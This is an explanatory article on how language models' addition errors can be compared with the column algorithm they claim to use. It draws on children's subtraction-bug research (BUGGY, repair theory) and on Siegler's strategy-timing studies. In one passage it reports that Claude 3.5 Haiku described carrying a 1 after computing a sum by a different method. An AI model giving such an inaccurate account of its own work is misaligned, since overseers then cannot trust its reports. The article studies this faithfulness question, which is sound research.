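# What language models' arithmetic errors reveal about their procedures, compared with the algorithms they state

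## What is compared when a model's errors are set against its explanation?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Nobody programs it to do arithmetic. It learns what arithmetic it can from training text, which contains both worked sums and many explanations of how to do them. A model that gives the sum of two numbers can therefore usually also describe a method for adding them, nearly always the school method of adding column by column from the right and carrying.

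Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked several leading 2025 models to add pairs of random numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except in one model that could use a computer program to do the sum. The wrong answers are evidence about how a model adds. They can be compared with its explanation by checking whether its stated algorithm, meaning the procedure it says it uses, would produce the same errors.

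### Adding by columns

The school method, or column algorithm, adds one column at a time. For 4570 + 3450, you write one number under the other so that the digits line up, and you start with the units. The raw column sum is the sum of the two digits in a column, before any carry from the right is added. If the raw column sum plus the incoming carry is 10 or more, you write only the last digit of that total in the answer and carry a 1 to the next column.

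| Column | Raw column sum | Incoming carry | Total | Digit written | Outgoing carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tens | 7 + 5 = 12 | 0 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 5 + 4 = 9 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Thousands | 4 + 3 = 7 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

The written digits, from the bottom row up, give 8020. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, put the procedure into two formulas. Number the columns from the right, beginning with 0. Let $t_i$ be the raw column sum in column $i$ and $c_i$ the carry coming in, with $c_0 = 0$. Then the digit to write, $s_i$, and the carry to pass on, $c_{i+1}$, are

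$$s_i = (t_i + c_i) \bmod 10, \qquad c_{i+1} = \left\lfloor \frac{t_i + c_i}{10} \right\rfloor$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Each carry depends on the one before it, which is why the method starts at the right.

When two numbers are added, the carry is never more than 1, and it usually doesn't affect digits far from where it arose. A column whose digits sum to 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits sum to 10 or more always does. The outgoing carry depends on the incoming one only when the digits sum to 9. In 4570 + 3450, the hundreds digits sum to 9, so whether the answer begins with 7 or 8 depends on the tens column, two places to the right of that first digit. In 147 + 255, an example from Baeumel and colleagues, the tens digits sum to 9, and the answer begins with 4 instead of 3 because 7 + 5 in the units column produces a carry. In longer numbers, a run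 of columns that each sum to 9 can extend this dependence across the whole addition.

### Writing the answer from the left

A model asked for only the answer writes 8020 in the opposite order, starting with the 8. It reads and writes text in units called tokens, which may be words, parts of words, or digits. Each run of the network, called a pass, takes in all the tokens so far and produces one new token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. The model can't write down intermediate steps during a pass, so any calculation needed for the next token has to happen inside the network.

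How much of the answer a model must work out in one forward pass depends on how it splits numbers into tokens. Gemma 3 treats each digit as a separate token, and Bie and colleagues found strong evidence that Gemini 2.5 does too. GPT-5 splits a number into groups of three digits from the left, with any leftover digits in a shorter final group, and Claude Opus 4.1 appears to do much the same. With this grouping, 4570 becomes 457 and 0, and the first token of a correct answer is 802, so the model must work out three digits of the answer and both carries in a single pass.

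A single-digit model needs only the 8 on its first pass and, as *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) points out, can leave the remaining digits to later passes. But the 8 is the difficult digit, because it comes at the end of the chain of carries and the model has to produce it before writing out the working for any column.

The task is still possible, because all eight digits of the problem are in the input and a network could in principle work out every carry internally before writing anything. Training does little to encourage this directly, since the score at each position depends only on the token due there. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) studied what networks do under these conditions. They trained small networks from scratch on three-digit sums, some with the digits in normal order and some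 with the digits reversed, so that the units came first and the network didn't need to look ahead. Then, at the equals sign, they used a linear probe (a simple classifier that tries to read a value off a network's internal activity) to look for answer digits that the network had yet to write.

In networks that took every digit as its own token, the probe recovered the second digit of the answer 11% of the time with reversed numbers, which is about chance, and 29% of the time with normal ones. In networks that read each number whole but wrote the answer digit by digit, the rate rose from 12% with reversed numbers to 69% with normal ones. So networks do develop some lookahead without any direct reward for it, because the first digit is hard to get right otherwise. Although the probe recovered the second digit only 29% of the time in the digit-by-digit networks given normal numbers, those networks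 got all their test sums right, so presumably they represented the carry in some form without representing the whole digit.

So the order in which a model writes the digits doesn't by itself indicate which method it used. A network that internally formed raw column sums and passed carries leftwards would, for this comparison, be running the column algorithm, even though it wrote the leading 8 first.

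### The procedure and the two kinds of statement about it

The procedure that produced an answer is the computation that took place inside the network or, in some cases, outside it. For example, the version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that Bie and colleagues tested with code execution mostly got its sums from short Python scripts. The answer alone doesn't show what the procedure was, but people can read what a model writes about its method, which it may do at two different moments.

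A chain of thought is the text a model writes before its final answer, made up of intermediate steps that it can read back as it continues. For addition, these steps often spell out the column algorithm. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a fixed form that runs from right to left and records, for each column, the two digits, the incoming carry, the total, the digit to write and the carry to pass on. For example, the tens column of 4570 + 3450 becomes "7 + 5 + carry 0 = 12; write 2 and carry 1". The model can then read the carry when it adds the hundreds column. It still computes each token in a single pass, but each pass has much less to compute. To write the final answer, 8020, the model only needs to copy the four digits it has already written, in reverse order.

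A retrospective explanation is one the model gives after its answer. If the model writes 8020 and someone then asks how it got there, nothing in its reply can have helped produce the 8020. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) makes the same distinction between the pass that decides an answer, which may depend on text the model has already written, and the pass that explains an answer already fixed.

The literature often doesn't distinguish between the steps a model writes before answering and the explanation it gives afterward. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) calls both "self-explanation". *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists among the failures of chain of thought a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying the 1 after adding 36 and 59 by a different method. But according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts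 of a large language model* (2025), the model gave that description when asked about an answer it had already given. This retrospective explanation doesn't show whether the model would have followed the steps if it had written them first.

Either kind of statement is faithful if it corresponds to the computation that produced the answer. Barez and colleagues ask that it identify the causally important factors and describe correctly how they led to the answer, but not that it list every internal operation. They divide this into four requirements. Changing a stated step must change the answer. The answer must depend on the stated reasoning and not on something else. The statement must include every critical cause. The reasoning should also be sound, though they apply this requirement less strictly because a model can reason badly and report it accurately.

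A faithful explanation of a wrong answer would describe a procedure that can produce that error. If a model answers 7920 and then describes flawless column addition, its explanation cannot fully account for the answer, because flawless column addition gives 8020. The explanation is consistent with two possibilities: the model may have used the column algorithm and made a slip, an unsystematic lapse in a procedure it otherwise has, or it may have done something else.

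The requirement that steps matter is fairly easy to test on a chain of thought. A researcher can change a carry in the written steps, leave the rest alone, and see whether the next digit changes. The fixed form in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* is designed for this test. The same test cannot work on a retrospective explanation, because editing it cannot change an answer that came earlier. Evidence about its faithfulness has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's errors.

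Herrewijnen and colleagues separate an explanation's faithfulness from its plausibility, which is how well it fits what people expect. Column addition is a very plausible account of 8020, but that doesn't show that it is faithful. They doubt that such accounts are faithful, partly because they hold that a model has no access to the process behind its own output. That claim seems too strong. When a model explains itself, its later passes can draw on internal values that the network computed for earlier tokens, so the design does not rule out access. Whether an explanation uses the real cause has to be found out by experiment. The test in *What Would Falsify It?* is to change a known cause of an answer, then check whether the change affects the computation behind the explanation.

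### What a wrong answer can show

Correct answers give little evidence of the procedure used. One person adds 4570 and 3450 by columns. Another works from the left, getting 7000, then 7900, then adding the remaining 120. A third notices the final zeros, adds 457 and 345, and puts a zero back on the end. All three get 8020, and even many more correct answers would not show which method each person used.

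Wrong answers can reveal more about the procedure. If a model answers 7920 instead of 8020, a lost carry from the tens column in the column algorithm would explain both wrong digits, because the hundreds digit would stay at 9 and nothing would carry into the thousands, leaving that digit at 7. If the model answers 7020, the hundreds digit is right, so the carry from the tens did arrive, and the missing carry is the one from the hundreds to the thousands.

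These readings assume that the digits in each column were added correctly before any carry. Someone who carries perfectly but believes that 5 + 4 is 8 will also write 7920, and someone who believes that 4 + 3 is 6 will write 7020. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) assumes that a model generally gets the raw column sum right, and reports a separate check of that assumption. Under this assumption, a digit that is one too low implies a lost carry, and a digit that is one too high implies an invented one.

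The wrong answer shows where a carry was lost but not which method produced the error, and checking raw column sums doesn't resolve this. The person who works from the left can also end at 7920 by reaching 7900, then losing the hundred when adding 120.

Identifying the method behind a set of answers requires many wrong answers, as well as the sums answered correctly. A person who never carries will go wrong on every sum that needs a carry and on no others, while a tired person will make scattered errors. Psychologists who studied children's written subtraction traced many wrong answers to small, stable faults in procedure, which they called bugs. A procedure's error signature is the set of wrong answers it would produce, together with the problems on which it would produce them. Each way of getting the column algorithm wrong has its own error signature, and so do other ways of adding.

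A stated algorithm implies a prediction about the model's answers, even if the model doesn't spell it out, and that prediction should be tested against answers produced in the way the explanation describes. A retrospective explanation of mental addition should be compared with answers the model gave without written steps, and a chain of thought with the answer that follows it. Separating the two cases takes care. Bie and colleagues told models to "Write just the answer", which keeps steps out of the reply. But some of their models were reasoning models, which are trained to write intermediate steps before they reply, often where the user can't see them. An error from such a model may have arisen in those steps rather than in a single pass through the model.

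## How were children's faulty procedures worked out from their wrong answers?

Long before language models, teachers had to judge children's arithmetic from homework that often showed only the problem and the answer. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher believed for much of a school year that he made arithmetic errors at random. In one word problem, he had to add 2975 and 1828. He worked it out on scrap paper and gave the answer 3191. The teacher saw only that number and assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well as with arithmetic.

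His answer follows from a rule of writing the digit he should have carried and dropping the other. In the units column, 5 + 8 makes 13, so he wrote 1. The tens, 7 + 2, needed no carry, so he wrote 9. In the hundreds, 9 + 8 makes 17, so he wrote 1 again. In the thousands he wrote 3. He made the same mistake in multiplication, where he worked out 8 × 6 = 48 and wrote the 4. Brown and colleagues concluded from cases like this that children follow procedures remarkably well, but that the procedures are often wrong.

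### Running every bug on the test

Finding such a rule by hand is slow. John Seely Brown and Richard Burton automated the search in a program called BUGGY, described in *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (1978). They represented a skill as a network of small procedures that call one another. In subtraction, one procedure deals with a column, another takes the difference between two digits, a third borrows (takes 1 from the next digit to the left and adds 10 to the current one), and a fourth handles borrowing when that next digit is 0. A computer can run the network on any problem.

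You can then represent a bug by replacing one small procedure with a faulty version and running the network again with everything else unchanged. The boy's case shows why this is a sensible way to describe errors. If addition and multiplication both call the same procedure for writing down a two-digit result, a fault in that procedure will cause errors in both.

To diagnose a child, the program compares the child's answers with those each altered network gives to the same test. In *Repair Theory*, Brown and VanLehn (1980) said that a bug existed only if it generated every digit of the child's answers to an entire test, so a match was very unlikely to be a coincidence.

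A bug is much more informative than a remark that the child has trouble with zeros, because it predicts the digits of the wrong answer. *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) describes a bug called Borrow-Across-Zero, in which the child skips over a zero and borrows from the digit beyond it. Take 305 − 117. The child borrows from the 3, which drops to 2, and the units become 15 − 7 = 8. The tens column still reads 0 − 1, so the child borrows from the hundreds again, leaving 1 there, and writes 10 − 1 = 9. The hundreds are then 1 − 1 = 0, and the answer is 98 instead of 188. If you knew only that the child couldn't borrow across a zero, you could predict that 305 − 117 would go wrong and 315 − 117 would come out right, but not that the wrong answer would be 98.

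BUGGY's candidate diagnoses were 55 bugs and pairs of those bugs, about 3,000 in all. According to *Student Modelling* (VanLehn, 1987), the program did most of its work before any child sat the test. It computed every candidate's answer to the first problem and put the candidates that gave the same answer on the same branch. It then split each branch by the answers to the second problem, and so on. With a well-chosen test, every candidate ends up alone at the end of its own path, so a child's answers lead straight to the diagnosis.

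Children also make slips, such as taking 5 from 9 and writing 3, and a single slip would lead down the wrong branch. The program therefore searched for the diagnosis that required the fewest slips.

Brown and Burton tried the system on 20,000 test items from 1,300 schoolchildren. By 1980, after several thousand tests, Brown and VanLehn had catalogued 89 subtraction bugs and were finding only a few new ones. They reported that the catalogue accounted for a substantial number of children's errors. It did not cover all of them, and some children's answers fitted no consistent bug.

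### Two subtraction problems

A diagnosis needs more than one answer, as the problems 52 − 17 and 304 − 126 show. A child with the bug that the catalogue lists as Smaller-From-Larger never borrows and always takes the smaller digit in a column from the larger. On 52 − 17, this child takes 2 from 7 and 1 from 5, which gives 45. On 304 − 126, every column gives 2, so the answer is 222.

Another child borrows correctly except when the next digit is 0. The child then adds ten to the units but doesn't reduce any other digit, a bug called Stops-Borrow-At-Zero. The child correctly answers 35 to 52 − 17, which has no zero. On 304 − 126, the units become 14 − 6 = 8, and the zero stays as it is. For the tens, 0 − 2, the child borrows from the 3 in the usual way and gets 8, and the hundreds give 2 − 1 = 1. The child's answer is 188 instead of 178.

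The table adds two more bugs from the catalogue and a third problem.

| Procedure | 52 − 17 | 304 − 126 | 304 − 106 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct subtraction | 35 | 178 | 198 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 45 | 222 | 202 |
| Borrow-No-Decrement: adds ten, never reduces the next digit | 45 | 288 | 208 |
| Stops-Borrow-At-Zero | 35 | 188 | 208 |
| Don't-Decrement-Zero: turns the zero into 10 instead of 9 | 35 | 188 | 1108 |

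You couldn't tell from the 45 alone whether the child never borrows or borrows without taking one from the next column, and you might think from the 35 alone that nothing was wrong. The second problem settles both cases. The 188 alone would also be weak evidence, because it is one digit off and could be a slip. Together with a correct 35 and the same error on other problems with a zero in that place, it points to a fault in borrowing from zero.

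The last two bugs still give the same answers on the pair. A child who leaves the zero alone and then borrows for it from the 3 gets 10 − 2 in the tens column, and so does a child who immediately turns the zero into a 10. Their answers differ on 304 − 106, where the zero is above another zero. The first child has 0 − 0 and writes 0, while the second has 10 − 0 and writes both digits of the 10 in one column. But Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-No-Decrement give the same answer to 304 − 106, so 52 − 17 is still needed to distinguish them. A researcher comparing candidate procedures with a language model's answers also has to choose problems on which those procedures give different answers.

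### Several bugs at once

Many children have more than one bug, and bugs can hide each other. VanLehn works through a case with two bugs, Smaller-From-Larger and one in which the child writes 0 whenever the top digit is 0 and the bottom digit isn't.

| Bug | 50 − 28 | 712 − 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes 0 for zero minus any digit | 30 | 706 |
| Smaller-From-Larger | 38 | 744 |
| Both | 30 | 744 |

The first bug affects 712 − 56 even though neither number contains a zero, because borrowing for the units turns the 1 in the tens column into a 0. A child who also has the second bug never borrows, so that zero never appears. You therefore have to run the two bugs together to predict the errors of the combination, because you can't get them by adding up the errors of each bug.

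BUGGY handled pairs of bugs by listing them all in advance. Burton had found children with four bugs at once, and listing every group of four would have meant about 9 million candidates. His later program, DEBUGGY, built combinations as it went, starting with a small set of bugs, perhaps ten, that each explained some of the child's answers. It paired these with one another and with a stored list of bugs that are often hidden by others. It kept the best-fitting of the 200 or so resulting candidates and combined them again, until the match stopped improving. This let it find up to four or five bugs in one child.

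A third version, IDEBUGGY, also chose the problems. It kept a list of the diagnoses that still fitted the child's answers and tried to construct a problem on which each would give a different result. For a child who had answered 35 and 188, a problem such as 304 − 106 would separate the remaining diagnoses.

A program that can combine several bugs and allow for a few slips can fit many sets of answers, including some that arose in another way. VanLehn warns that if a child's real bug is missing from the library, the program will try to match it with a combination of other bugs, and the diagnosis may be completely wrong.

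### Why these bugs and not others

Brown and VanLehn called their own catalogue of bugs an ad hoc theory. It accounts for an error by matching it to a bug already on the list, but it doesn't show why children have those bugs and not thousands of others. They tried to explain this with repair theory.

Brown and VanLehn start from the correct procedure, written as a set of rules, and delete one. The deleted rule stands for something the child has forgotten or never learned. The child then follows the remaining rules until they call for a step that can't be carried out, which Brown and VanLehn call an impasse. A computer program would stop there, but a child taking a test improvises, which they call a repair.

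Suppose the missing rule is the one that calls for borrowing when the top digit is too small. On 52 − 17 the child reaches 2 − 7 and is stuck. Brown and VanLehn consider four ways out:

- Skipping the column leaves a blank in the answer.
- Giving up leaves the problem unfinished.
- Swapping the two digits gives 5, and so 45, which is Smaller-From-Larger.
- Going back to counting, the child may reason that someone with two apples who loses seven has none left. This gives 0 in the units and 40 as the answer.

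They had seen all four in children's work. A child who knows how to borrow but has no rule for borrowing from zero reaches an impasse on 304 − 126 when trying to take 1 from 0. If the child skips that step and carries on, the answer is 188, an error called Stops-Borrow-At-Zero. If the child moves left and takes the 1 from the 3, the answer is 88, an error called Borrow-Across-Zero.

The theory treats the choice of repair as independent of the impasse, so any repair may follow any impasse. This limits ad hoc explanations, because theorists who add a repair to explain one bug must also accept what it would do at every other impasse, and much of that may be behaviour nobody has seen. For example, one child answered 7654 − 31 with 4323, reusing the 3 wherever the bottom row was blank. To explain this, Brown and VanLehn let the child look to the right for a missing digit. But when borrowing from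 zero, the same repair would have children reduce the column they were borrowing for, which seemed implausible and which nobody had observed.

To rule out such cases they added what they call critics, general expectations about what written subtraction looks like. A child who has one of these expectations will reject a repair that violates it. One critic forbids reducing the same digit twice, and another forbids a blank in the middle of an answer. The second critic rules out a procedure that experts judged too absurd for any child, but it also rules out the skipped column in the list above, which children do produce.

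The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were bugs already observed in children, ten had not been observed, one was correct subtraction, and one was an absurd procedure in which a child borrows perfectly, even across zeros, but only ever works on the units column. The best evidence for the theory is that researchers found six of the predicted bugs in children's work between September and December 1979. VanLehn adds that when researchers put the theory's predictions into DEBUGGY's library and reanalysed old tests, some children's answers fitted much better than before.

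The theory's obvious weakness is coverage, since it accounts for only 21 of the 89 known bugs. Brown and VanLehn could raise the number to 43 by letting an impasse arise under certain extra conditions, such as whenever the top digit is 0, but they left these conditions out of the theory because they had chosen them to fit the data. They suspected that many of the remaining bugs came from how children learn. For example, a child who has practised borrowing only on two-digit numbers may conclude that you always borrow from the leftmost digit, because that is always correct in those problems.

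### Missing rules without repairs

Richard Young and Tim O'Shea offered a simpler account in *Errors in Children's Subtraction* (1981). They too modelled subtraction as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action, and they produced common errors by removing, adding or replacing rules. Their model had no second stage in which the child gets stuck and improvises. For example, to model a child who borrows in every column, they replaced the rule for when to borrow with a rule to borrow every time. They suggested that a child might acquire such a rule from a run of examples that all required borrowing.

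A child can also have a rule whose condition is too loose. *Production system model of skill-correction*, lecture notes on models of this kind, describes a rule that doesn't distinguish a zero above a digit from a zero below it. A child with that rule might write 0 for 7 − 0. According to the notes, repeated practice of one new skill may not help, and may even hinder, if the child's problem is knowing when to use it.

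Brown and VanLehn found these explanations insightful but too unconstrained. Not every possible edit produces a bug that children have, so the theorist must pick the edits that do and then explain each one plausibly. When they tried this themselves, they could give several explanations for every bug.

How much a missing rule can explain depends on what the remaining rules do. In Brown and VanLehn's model, the step that subtracts two digits cannot run when the top one is smaller, so a child who lacks the borrowing rule gets stuck and needs a repair. But the child may instead have learned this step as finding the difference between two digits, in whichever order. Then the missing rule leads directly to Smaller-From-Larger, and the child never notices a problem. Both versions give 45 and 222, and they agree on every other subtraction problem too, so answers alone cannot separate them. Brown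 and VanLehn suggested timing children as they worked, which might tell the two versions apart, because a child who is inventing a repair should pause just before it.

### Bugs that don't last

The most serious objection is to the idea that a bug is a stable fault. VanLehn reports that children's bugs appear and disappear over short periods, often with no teaching in between. A child may have one consistent bug on Monday and a different one on Thursday. Brown and VanLehn recall that they first reacted to this evidence with "shock and disbelief", because their comparison with computer programs had led them to expect a fault to stay until somebody fixed it.

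Stephen Payne and Helen Squibb raised the same difficulty for algebra in *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error* (1990). A mal-rule is a faulty rule, much the same as a bug. According to Scott's summary in *MADLab* (1995), students who showed signs of a particular bug did not show it consistently. If that is typical, a diagnosis from one test does little to predict what the student will do on the next.

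Repair theory offers an explanation for why a child's errors can change from day to day. According to a 1990 book by VanLehn, quoted in *Repair Theory (K. VanLehn)*, the child's underlying procedure and the gap in it are stable, and only the repair varies. A child who has no rule for borrowing from zero will get stuck at the same place every time, but may skip the step on one day and move to the next digit on another.

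This reply allows changes only between bugs that repair the same impasse, so it can't explain every change in a child's answers. A child who answers 304 − 126 with 188 this week might well write 88 next week, because the bugs that produce these answers, Stops-Borrow-At-Zero and Borrow-Across-Zero, both come from being unable to take 1 from 0. The same child should not switch to 278, which comes from turning the zero into a 9 and forgetting to reduce the 3, because in the theory that mistake involves no impasse.

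Brown and VanLehn had seen children switch between the first two bugs in both directions. They also found a few who changed repairs in the middle of a test. But in 1980 they described their evidence as informal, and they were still running a pilot experiment to verify the switching between tests.

The reply works less well for a child who makes an error on some problems and gets similar ones right. A missing rule should cause trouble whenever the child needs it, and a repair will only occasionally give the correct answer. Scott discusses another possibility, that some of the instability is only apparent and comes from looking for one bug at a time. For example, the child with two bugs in the earlier table answers 30 to 50 − 28, as the zero bug predicts, but 744 to 712 − 56, where that bug alone predicts 706. Anyone testing only for the zero bug would call it unstable, although neither bug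 has changed. Scott's experiments, on students' errors in the programming language Prolog, did not settle how much this masking of one bug by another matters for diagnosis.

A test has to collect enough answers for a diagnosis in one sitting. Brown and VanLehn advise against spreading the diagnosis over several sessions, because a child who changes repairs between sessions would look like a child who makes errors at random.

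### Libraries of faulty procedures

BUGGY could recognise only the bugs in its library, which people had to find by hand. A program can avoid this by storing parts of bugs instead of whole ones. VanLehn describes a 1984 system, ACM, that built each faulty rule from a list of possible conditions and a list of possible actions. With $P$ conditions, each of which a rule may include or leave out, and $A$ actions, there are about $A \times 2^P$ possible rules, so ten conditions and five actions give more than 5,000. To choose among them, the program needs many more answers from each child. *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* (2018), by Feldman and colleagues, takes up this approach. Its program searches for a way of combining basic skills into a procedure that would produce a student's answers, so nobody has to write the misconception down first.

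*MalruleLib* (Chen, Liu and Sonkar, 2026) returns to using a hand-built library, but a much broader one. It takes 101 faulty rules from 67 publications on mathematics education, ranging from whole-number arithmetic to early algebra. Each rule is written as a program that solves a problem the wrong way and shows its steps. One of them, Borrow-No-Decrement, gives 124 for 408 − 384. The library also contains 498 problem templates with the numbers left open, so the same faulty rule can appear in a bare calculation and in a story about a shop's stock.

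They used this library to test whether language models can do what BUGGY did. A model saw one wrong answer from an imaginary student and had to predict that student's answer to another problem. In one example, the student evaluates $\sqrt{x^2 + 25}$ at $x = 8$ and gets 13 by taking the square root of each term separately and adding 8 and 5. The next problem asks for the straight-line distance after walking 8 blocks east and 3 blocks north. The right prediction is 11, because the student would add 8 and 3.

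The nine models were open-weight models from 2024 and 2025, so they were much weaker than the best models of late 2026. On average they solved 65.7% of the problems. They predicted the student's wrong answer 56.1% of the time when the second problem had the same form as the first, and 40.5% when it had a different form. Seeing the student's written steps raised the second figure to 46.5%. The lower accuracy on different forms suggests that the models often copied a surface pattern without working out the student's rule. A single wrong answer can also fit more than one rule, as 45 does for 52 − 17, so some wrong predictions may be due to too little evidence.

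Chen and colleagues also described the faulty rule in words, so the model did not have to infer it, and asked the model to apply it. Average accuracy was only 32.3%. They suggest this is because a phrase such as "distribute the square root" does not specify exactly where the faulty step belongs, and because training pushes models to correct mistakes instead of reproducing them.

The comparison with learning from an example is not exact, because the test with descriptions covered all 101 rules, while the test across problem forms covered only the 77 with more than one template. Not every model did worse with a description. Llama-3.3-70B scored 39.6% with a description and 34.6% with an example, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.7% and 17.7%. Even so, these models often failed to carry out a procedure described in plain words, and the best score with a description was 53.9%, from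 a model that solved 70.1% of the problems correctly.

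## How did psychologists find out which strategy a child used, and could the child say?

The catalogue of subtraction bugs depended on children making many mistakes, but young children adding very small numbers don't make enough. Suppes and Groen (1967), in *Some counting models for first grade performance data on simple addition facts*, gave first graders the same simple sums on three days. By the third day the children made too few errors to analyse, so the researchers looked at how long each answer took instead.

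### Timing the count

Guy Groen and John Parkman (1972) used the same idea in the study that made it famous. They gave first graders sums no larger than 9, and the children answered by pressing one of ten buttons labelled 0 to 9. Groen and Parkman supposed that a child sets a mental counter to some starting number and then moves it up by ones. If every count takes about the same time, the solution time $T$ is

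$$T = a + b\,n$$

where $n$ is the number of counts, $b$ is the time per count, and $a$ covers everything else, such as reading the problem and pressing the button. They compared five versions of this model, which differ only in where the count starts.

| Where the count starts | Counts for 2 + 6 | Counts for 6 + 2 | Counts for 4 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At zero, counting out both numbers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
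| At the first number | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| At the second number | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| At the smaller number | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| At the larger number | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Pati, Rogers and Zhu (2017) recount in *A Rule-Based Computational Model of Cognitive Arithmetic* that the last version fitted best. Solution times grew with the smaller of the two numbers, regardless of their order. This suggests that a child given 3 + 6 thinks "6, 7, 8, 9", a strategy called counting on. Later studies found the same pattern in Europe and North America, in ordinary and special education, and in individual children as well as groups. For about 15 years, most psychologists accepted that first and second graders add by counting on.

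### What averaging hides

Robert Siegler challenged this in *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987). He timed kindergarteners, first graders and second graders on simple additions and collected their own accounts of how they had solved each problem. He summarised the results in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988). With all the trials pooled, solution times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number, which by itself would have supported the usual conclusion. But the children reported five approaches, and they reported counting on in only 36% of trials. Most children reported using at least three approaches.

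Siegler then sorted the trials by the strategy the child reported. When children said they had counted on, the counting model accounted for 86% of the variance in solution times, a better fit than in the pooled data. It accounted for less than 40% for each of the other reported strategies.

A made-up example shows how the pooled data could mislead. Suppose a child takes 2 seconds to recall any answer, and 2 seconds plus 1 second per count to work it out by counting on. The child counts on 40% of the time and recalls the answer the other 60%.

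| Smaller number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds when recalling | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Seconds when counting on | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Average over all trials | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 |

The child's time rises by a full second per count when the child counts, and not at all when the child recalls the answer. The averages over both kinds of trial lie exactly on a line that rises by 0.4 seconds per count. You might conclude from that perfect fit that the child always counts, at two and a half numbers a second, although the child never counts at that speed.

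The line is straight here only because the child counts equally often on every problem. If the child counted more often on harder problems, the averages would curve upwards, and the slope would depend on both how fast the child counted and when they chose to count.

Groen and Parkman had used a mixture of strategies to explain adults' times, which also grew with the smaller number. They suggested that adults recall most answers, all at roughly the same speed, and resort to counting on only when recall fails. Siegler's data showed that children mix strategies too. Siegler and Campbell, in *Diagnosing individual differences in strategy choice procedures*, note that a child may use one strategy on a problem and another a few minutes later. Researchers therefore have to identify the strategy on each trial, because a method that assigns one strategy to each child will miss these changes.

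### Choosing between recall and counting

If children have several strategies, something has to determine which one they use. Siegler and Jeff Shrager proposed an answer in 1984, in a computer model that other researchers later called strategy choice theory. In this model, each problem has an association of some strength with each of several answers, including wrong ones. For a young child, 5 + 3 might be associated with 8 but also with 6, 7 and 9. When the child tries to recall an answer, the probability of getting answer $j$ is its share of the total strength:

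$$P(j) = \frac{s_j}{\sum_k s_k}$$

In Siegler's example, the association between 2 + 1 and 3 has a strength of 0.80 out of a total of 1.00, so recall produces 3 on 80% of attempts. For 3 + 5, the strength is spread over several answers, and none is much stronger than the rest.

The child states a recalled answer only if its strength exceeds a threshold, called the confidence criterion. Otherwise the child may try to recall again or fall back on a slower method such as counting. This explains why children recall answers to easy problems and count on hard ones without first judging the difficulty. In Macmillan's *Young children's strategy choices in (a) addition, (b) subtraction, and (c) multiplication*, a textbook figure based on Siegler's data, 4- and 5-year-olds usually answer 2 + 2 from memory but usually work out 4 + 3 by an observable method such as counting from one.

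A later version of the model tracks how fast and accurate each strategy has been, and tends to choose the ones with better records. This explains why kindergarteners and first graders count on much more often for 9 + 1 than for 5 + 5. Compared with counting from one, counting on reduces the number of counts from 10 to 1 for 9 + 1, but only from 10 to 5 for 5 + 5. Young children also find each count harder when they start from a number other than one.

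Each time a child states an answer, right or wrong, that answer becomes more strongly associated with the problem. A child who miscounts 3 + 5 and says 7 is a little more likely to recall 7 next time. Accurate counting builds one strong association, so the child can soon recall the answer without counting, while inaccurate counting leaves several competing answers.

Children who don't know 8 × 4 often add up fours. They may add one four too few or too many, which gives 28 or 36, or make a small slip in the adding and get 33. Siegler reports that children make the same kinds of error when they recall answers, and so do adults under time pressure. In his model, these recall errors are old calculation errors stored in memory.

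This makes it harder to infer a procedure from a wrong answer. An answer of 36 to 8 × 4 could come from a child who just added nine fours, or from one who did no adding and recalled an answer left over from earlier mistakes. The error may reflect how the child learned the fact rather than how the child solved the problem this time. Earlier mistakes don't have to have a permanent effect, though. Siegler's simulation of multiplication got 8 × 9 wrong on eight of its first ten attempts and could still recover.

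Shrager later returned to the theory with Roussel Rahman, and in *A Small Math Model* (Rahman and Shrager, 2025) they rebuilt it as a small neural network. Its only inputs are pairs of numbers from 1 to 5 with an instruction to count up or to add, so it is not a language model. For each problem, the network assigns a probability to every possible answer. Rahman and Shrager measured its confidence by the entropy of these probabilities, which is low when one answer has nearly all the probability and high when many answers share it. When confidence in a sum is too low, the program switches to a finger-counting routine that relies on the counting the network has learned so far. The program then uses the result to train the network's recall.

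Early on, the network tended to answer 3 + 4 with 3 or 4, repeating a number from the problem, or with 5, continuing the sequence 3, 4, 5. Poor counting also produced answers near 7, such as 6 and 8. With practice these errors faded, and 7 became almost the only likely answer. Finger-counting rose at first, then fell to zero as recall took over. This shows that the theory can work in a neural network, but Rahman and Shrager built in the finger-counting and the rule for switching to it, so the result doesn't show whether a network trained on text would develop anything similar.

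### When the report is wrong

Siegler's 1987 results depended on children's reports of their own thinking and suggest that those reports were mostly accurate. In other experiments, people have described their own thinking incorrectly.

Siegler and Eric Jenkins looked for the moment when a child first counts on. They found nine 4- and 5-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing the strategy, gave them seven problems a day for about 30 sessions, and asked after each problem how they had solved it. Seven of the nine discovered counting on. Some knew they had found a new and better way to add. Others said they had counted from one, although the researchers had heard them count aloud from the larger number.

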